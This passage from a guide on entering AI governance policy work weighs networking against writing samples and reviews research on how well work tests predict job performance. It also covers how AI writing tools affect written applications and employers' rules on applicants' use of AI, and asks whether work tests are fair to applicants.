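Gordon recommends one-to-one conversations with people chosen for their employer or career, rather than general mingling at events. Gordon measures the benefit in "microhires", each a one-in-a-million chance of a job, and gives a targeted conversation 8,000 microhires, or a 0.8% chance, and a typical chat at a large event 600. The numbers are a joke, as the editors say, but the reasoning is sensible because a person chosen this way is more likely to remember the applicant, hear about suitable vacancies and give relevant advice. Gordon suggests preparing questions and ending by asking who else to talk to. Applicants without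 many office colleagues can start with former students of their university, people from their home state and people who work on their topic.

This view also has limits. Chilson already had an unusual pair of credentials when he entered policy, and he thinks their importance may be declining a little. He also advises newcomers to go deep on a neglected AI topic early, because anything useful they produce will improve on what existed before. That advice supports writing as much as networking.

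### Where the advice really conflicts

Some of the disagreement comes from the writers having different jobs in mind. Gordon recommends a blog post for think tanks, where some of Schneider's readers want to work, and a constituent letter for congressional offices, where staff have to answer voters. An applicant could follow both writers' advice by publishing one very good post and sending it to think tanks.

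A candidate who publishes every week has less time to spend a month rewriting the same two pages. The choice between publishing often and revising at length should depend on how the employer selects people. When markers don't know who wrote an answer, a large readership or a helpful contact can't raise the score, although practice at writing quickly might. A public record is more likely to help where the employer sees applicants' names or, like RAND, prefers people who have published.

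The advisers also disagree about whether to start with contacts or with work. Gordon tells interns to set up conversations early. Parsons describes networking as "often an output of substantive engagement", meaning that people find out whom to talk to by working on a subject. Starting with work seems better for someone with no policy background who is approaching strangers, because a short piece of work gives the strangers something to respond to. Starting with conversations suits interns, whose colleagues already expect them to ask for advice.

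Parsons says that policy judgement comes with time and matters less at the start than clear writing and quick research. IAPS looks for judgement above all, even though it accepts people with no policy experience. The two may mean different things by "judgement". It takes years to learn how a committee will react to a proposal, but a beginner can already choose a small question, drop a weak argument and admit where the evidence is inconclusive.

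### How an applicant might spend 20 hours

The table shows how an applicant with no policy experience might divide 20 free hours under each view. The numbers are illustrative, and none of these advisers proposed them.

| Activity | Polished piece | Regular publishing | Contacts and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading job adverts and choosing a target | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Research | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Writing and revising | 9 | 10 | 3 |
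| Getting comments and sending the work to people | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| One-to-one conversations, with preparation | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total hours** | **20** | **20** | **20** |

The first plan would produce a two-page memo or brief, revised after comments from two readers. The second would produce three short posts on one narrow topic. Schneider offers feedback to anyone who has written three posts they are proud of, so the applicant could get an expert reader. The third allows for about eight conversations and a one-page summary of a hearing, which the applicant would send to people before speaking with them.

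Twenty hours of work won't get an applicant the internship or degree that matters most in the third view, but the conversations might lead to an internship. The first plan is best for an applicant who needs a sample for CSET next week, because the summary from the third would be a page too short.

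## Whether writing tests pick the right people now that AI can write

All three ways of spending those 20 hours depend on employers being able to learn something about applicants from their writing. Psychologists have studied job-like tests for decades, and economists have started to measure how AI affects written applications. Most of this research is about other kinds of work, so it is only a rough guide to policy memos.

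### Do work tests predict performance?

Psychologists judge a hiring test by its predictive validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. It ranges from 0, when scores don't help predict performance, to 1, when they predict it perfectly. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing staff and put the validity of work tests at 0.54, slightly above structured interviews and intelligence tests, both at 0.51.

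That estimate now looks much too high. In *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, Roth and colleagues (2005) re-examined the older research and found that an influential review had counted quizzes about the job as work tests. Some of the older results left out the middle third of the people tested, which exaggerates a correlation. In others, the people rating job performance already knew the test scores or had run the test themselves. Six results with that last flaw averaged 0.69. Without the flawed results, the average was 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for unreliable measures of job performance.

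Sackett and colleagues also reached 0.33 in 2022. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why the estimates for many tests fell. About 80% of the studies tested current staff instead of applicants. Staff have already been selected somehow, so their scores may be bunched together, which lowers the correlation. Earlier reviewers corrected for this using the bunching in studies of applicants, where it is often severe. It is usually slight among current staff, so the corrections were too large. For work tests, the cleaner set of studies probably matters more than this correction problem, because Roth and colleagues had reached 0.33 years before this argument was published.

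Oh, Le and Roth reply that bunching can matter among current staff too. Sackett and colleagues accept this for employers who hired one applicant in ten or fewer using something very similar to the test under study, but they doubt that many studies meet both conditions. An AI governance organisation could easily meet them. If it compared its own fellows' work test scores with their later performance, it would have almost no low scorers, and the test would seem less useful than it is.

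To see what 0.33 means in practice, suppose 100 people apply and the employer hires the ten with the highest test scores. Fifty of the applicants would do well, meaning they would perform better than the median applicant. Suppose also that scores and later performance both follow bell curves (a bivariate normal distribution).

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Hires who do well |
|---|---|---|
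| 0 | Choosing at random, without a test | 50% |
| 0.21 | Low end of the range in Sackett and colleagues | 65% |
| 0.33 | Average in Sackett and colleagues | 73% |
| 0.45 | High end of the same range | 81% |
| 0.54 | Schmidt and Hunter | 86% |

With the test, about seven of the ten hires succeed, compared with five without it. The employer also turns away about 43 people who would have done well. Even a perfect test would turn away 40, because there are only ten places, so a rejection is weak evidence that an applicant would have done badly in the job.

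The gain from a work test is smaller than the table suggests, because employers who don't set one still have CVs and interviews. Structured interviews now have the highest average, at 0.42, although results vary widely between studies. Tests of general reasoning average 0.31 in older studies and 0.23 in studies from this century. GovAI's reasoning test may therefore be a weaker predictor than the work test that follows it, though it is far cheaper to run. Roth and colleagues estimated that adding a work test to a reasoning test raises the correlation by 0.06.

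These averages cover jobs from receptionist and truck driver to scientist, and Roth and colleagues found no clear trend as jobs got more complex. Only one of their results came from real applicants. Memos may also be harder to mark than many of the tasks studied. An observer with a checklist can see whether a soldier has repaired a radio, but two readers may disagree about whether a recommendation is convincing. Averaging two markers' scores helps. If the scores correlate at 0.5, for example, averaging them would raise a test's validity from 0.33 to 0.38, and the share of successful hires from 73% to 76%.

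### What Open Philanthropy learned in 2018

The closest published case to AI governance hiring is from 2018, when Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recruited research analysts. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes a résumé screen, three paid remote work tests, an interview and a three-month trial in the office. Markers did not know whose tests they were reading. Open Philanthropy hired one applicant straight away because of outstanding test results. Twelve others did the trial, and four of them got jobs.

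Even after three tests, the hiring team usually couldn't tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser thinks this was partly because nobody at Open Philanthropy had done the analysts' work before. The tests also had problems. One simulated the evaluation of a possible grant and was somewhat informative, but it may have unfairly favored people who already knew certain ideas. Others came from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had refined them over several years. They were fairer and more reliable but less like the job. Muehlhauser thought it could take several more rounds of trying out tests to get good ones.

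This is one organisation's impression, and the organisation has no scores for the people it rejected early. It is still a reason not to put much faith in a memo test that an employer has just written. The account is also eight years old, and Coefficient Giving's current recruiting lead is more positive about work tests.

To find out how well memo tests work, several organisations would have to pool their results. Two people would mark each memo without knowing the author, and a supervisor who had not seen the scores would rate each hire a year later. The employers would also need to hire some people with middling scores, because otherwise the hires' scores would be bunched too closely together. A single think tank is too small to do this. With 50 hires, a test whose true correlation with supervisor ratings was 0.33 could easily show a correlation anywhere between 0.06 and 0.56.

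### Does AI make written applications useless?

Employers used to learn something about an applicant's ability from a carefully tailored application, because tailoring took effort and capable applicants found it easier. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, where people apply for small coding jobs with a short proposal and a price. Their data covered 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024, and they used a language model to score how closely proposals engaged with the job advert.

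Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored helped an applicant as much as a $26 price cut, on jobs worth $30 to $250. Applicants who wrote tailored proposals had spent longer on them and were more likely to complete the job. Once AI tools had spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from proposals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

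The simulation assumes that writing is useless to employers, which is more extreme than what has happened so far. In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025, revised November 2026), Cui, Dias and Ye studied the same website after it launched an AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. Employers looked more at workers' past record on the site, and the researchers found no sign that fewer people got hired or completed their jobs, though they call that result preliminary.

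Two of their other findings matter for newcomers to AI governance. Tailoring lost value even in letters that people wrote without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had used it. If employers rely on past work instead, applicants without any will find it harder to get started.

A Freelancer.com proposal is very different from a policy memo, though. Before ChatGPT, the average proposal had 89 words and took about a minute and a half, including the time spent reading the advert. A memo writer has to choose a problem, weigh evidence and reject options, so memos could stay informative after cover letters no longer are. But these data are from 2023 and 2024, and AI can now research and write a competent memo, so memos may not stay informative either.

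AI doesn't always make selection worse. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, treat the quality of an application as a sum:

> quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + chance

The employer wants to measure an applicant's expertise but sees only the combined result of that expertise and AI's help. If AI gave everyone the same boost, the employer could subtract it. If AI mostly helps weaker applicants, applications look more alike. If it helps experts much more, they become easier to spot.

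In one set of experiments, job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and evaluators guessed how expert each writer was. ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% on average. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators judged their expertise more accurately. A complete ban on AI could therefore hide the ability of someone writing in a second language.

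### Which formats still work

The formats below are listed from least to most revealing. The order is a judgement based on how each one works, because these studies did not compare them.

| Format | What AI can do | What the employer can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Writing sample | Research, write and edit all of it | What the applicant considers good work, and which topics interest them |
| Untimed test at home | The same | How applicants compare on one question, if they all follow the same AI rule |
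| Timed test at home | Draft two pages in a minute or so | How well people write quickly, if they are honest about AI |
| Timed test under supervision | Very little | How well they write and reason without help |
| Live interview about the applicant's own memo | Help with preparation | Whether they understand the memo and can defend or change it |

Timed take-home tests have probably lost the most value for picking candidates. The time limit used to stop people from polishing their answers for days, but it hardly affects someone who uses AI. A ban on AI therefore mainly slows down the candidates who obey it.

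An interviewer could ask the candidate why the CISA memo gives two counts of fixed flaws, or what CISA should do if only five of the 20 projects join the pilot. A candidate who had submitted AI text without checking it would struggle, but one who had used AI and then worked through the evidence might answer very well, and many employers would be happy with that. Interviews favour people who think well aloud, which is a reason to use one alongside a written test rather than instead of it.

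### What employers allow

Anthropic has relaxed its rules on applicants' use of AI. In early 2025 it asked them not to use AI assistants at all, so that it could assess their interest in the company and their communication skills without AI. Fortune (February 2025) noted that the request covered every vacancy, including those for legislative analysts. By July, Anthropic was letting applicants use its own model, Claude, for parts of the process. Fortune (July 2025) pointed out that a ban is hard to police and that Anthropic itself uses Claude to write job descriptions and improve interview questions.

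Anthropic asks applicants to write the first draft of their résumé and answers themselves and then use Claude to refine it (*How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, 2025). They may also use Claude to prepare for interviews, but they may not use AI in take-home assessments or live interviews unless Anthropic says so. Britain's Judicial Appointments Commission, which selects judges, similarly lets candidates improve their own text with AI but doesn't let them use it in any test.

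The adverts for the latest GovAI and IAPS fellowships don't include a rule on applicants' use of AI. Applicants to either, or to Horizon, should check the instructions on the form and the work test, and ask if these don't mention AI. GovAI has not linked its reasoning test to AI. IAPS now relies less on answers written at home than it did in 2024, because it uses recorded and live interviews, but it hasn't linked this change to AI either.

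A good argument for allowing AI in work tests is that policy staff can use it on the job, and Sackett and colleagues found that job-specific tests tend to predict performance best. An employer could give applicants an AI-written memo containing a false figure and a weak option, and ask them to correct it. The argument for a ban is that people who can't reason through a problem alone may not notice when AI gets it wrong. To decide between the two, an employer could give the same applicants one supervised test without AI and another with it, then check which score better predicts the quality of their work a year later.

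When employers use AI to mark applications, applicants could gain or lose by their choice of chatbot. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that AI markers favored cover letters from particular models regardless of the candidate's quality. In a small check, however, Galdin and Silbert found that their language model's scores differed from a person's no more than two people's scores differed from each other. Anthropic says it doesn't let Claude make hiring decisions.

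### Is the cost to applicants fair?

Work tests take a lot of time from candidates, most of whom won't get the job. If fifty candidates each take a five-hour test for one post, they spend 250 hours in total, and 49 of them get nothing except perhaps a fee. Payment helps people who would otherwise lose income, but someone with a full-time job and small children may still have to give up most of a Saturday.

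Some applicants are glad to take work tests. NatKiilu (2024), a young woman based in Africa, has applied to organisations in effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI governance. In *Reflections on some experiences in EA*, she writes that she finds applications stressful but loves work tests, and she praises the organisations that pay for them. A test gives someone far from Washington or London a chance to compete on their work.

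Open Philanthropy worried in 2018 that its process was too demanding. It paid for the tests and gave trial participants a salary, health insurance and help with moving, plus three months' severance if it didn't hire them. Fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew, which Muehlhauser took as a sign that it had lost fewer good candidates than it feared. The figure is only partly reassuring because it excludes people who read about the three-month trial and never applied. Trial participants also told Open Philanthropy that the programme was more stressful than it had realised.

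Most of the unpaid time goes into the first form, which gets less attention than work tests. If each of GovAI's 15,000 yearly applications takes one hour, applicants together spend about eight years of full-time work on them. Paying the few who reach the work test doesn't reduce this unpaid time, but a shorter form would, and so would a limit on answers like Horizon's 200 words. IAPS's two-hour guideline in 2024 was sensible but impossible to enforce, so people with more free time could still spend longer.

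Anonymous marking deals with favouritism, but it can't change who applies or what they already know. Of the 58 applicants who did best on Open Philanthropy's anonymously marked tests, 90% had heard about the job through several sources in its networks. Muehlhauser was also disappointed by how little diversity there was among applicants.

Scores can differ between groups even when markers don't know who wrote what. Sackett and colleagues list an average gap between White and Black test-takers of 0.67 standard deviations on work tests, compared with 0.79 on reasoning tests and 0.23 in structured interviews. These figures come from many occupations and don't show what causes the gaps. They suggest that hiding names isn't enough to make a process fair, and that employers should think carefully before using a reasoning test to screen people out early.

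One advantage of work tests is that, as Sackett and colleagues point out, applicants can improve at job tasks through study and practice more easily than they can raise their general reasoning ability. Employers could make the tests fairer by publishing an old one with a good answer, and by supplying the background reading so that insiders have less of a head start.

Employers could test how much of an applicant's time they need, though how much they may reasonably ask for is also partly a moral question. An employer with a five-hour test could ask applicants to save a copy of their work after two hours, then have different people mark the two versions. If both sets of marks rank the applicants in nearly the same order, the employer gained little from the last three hours.
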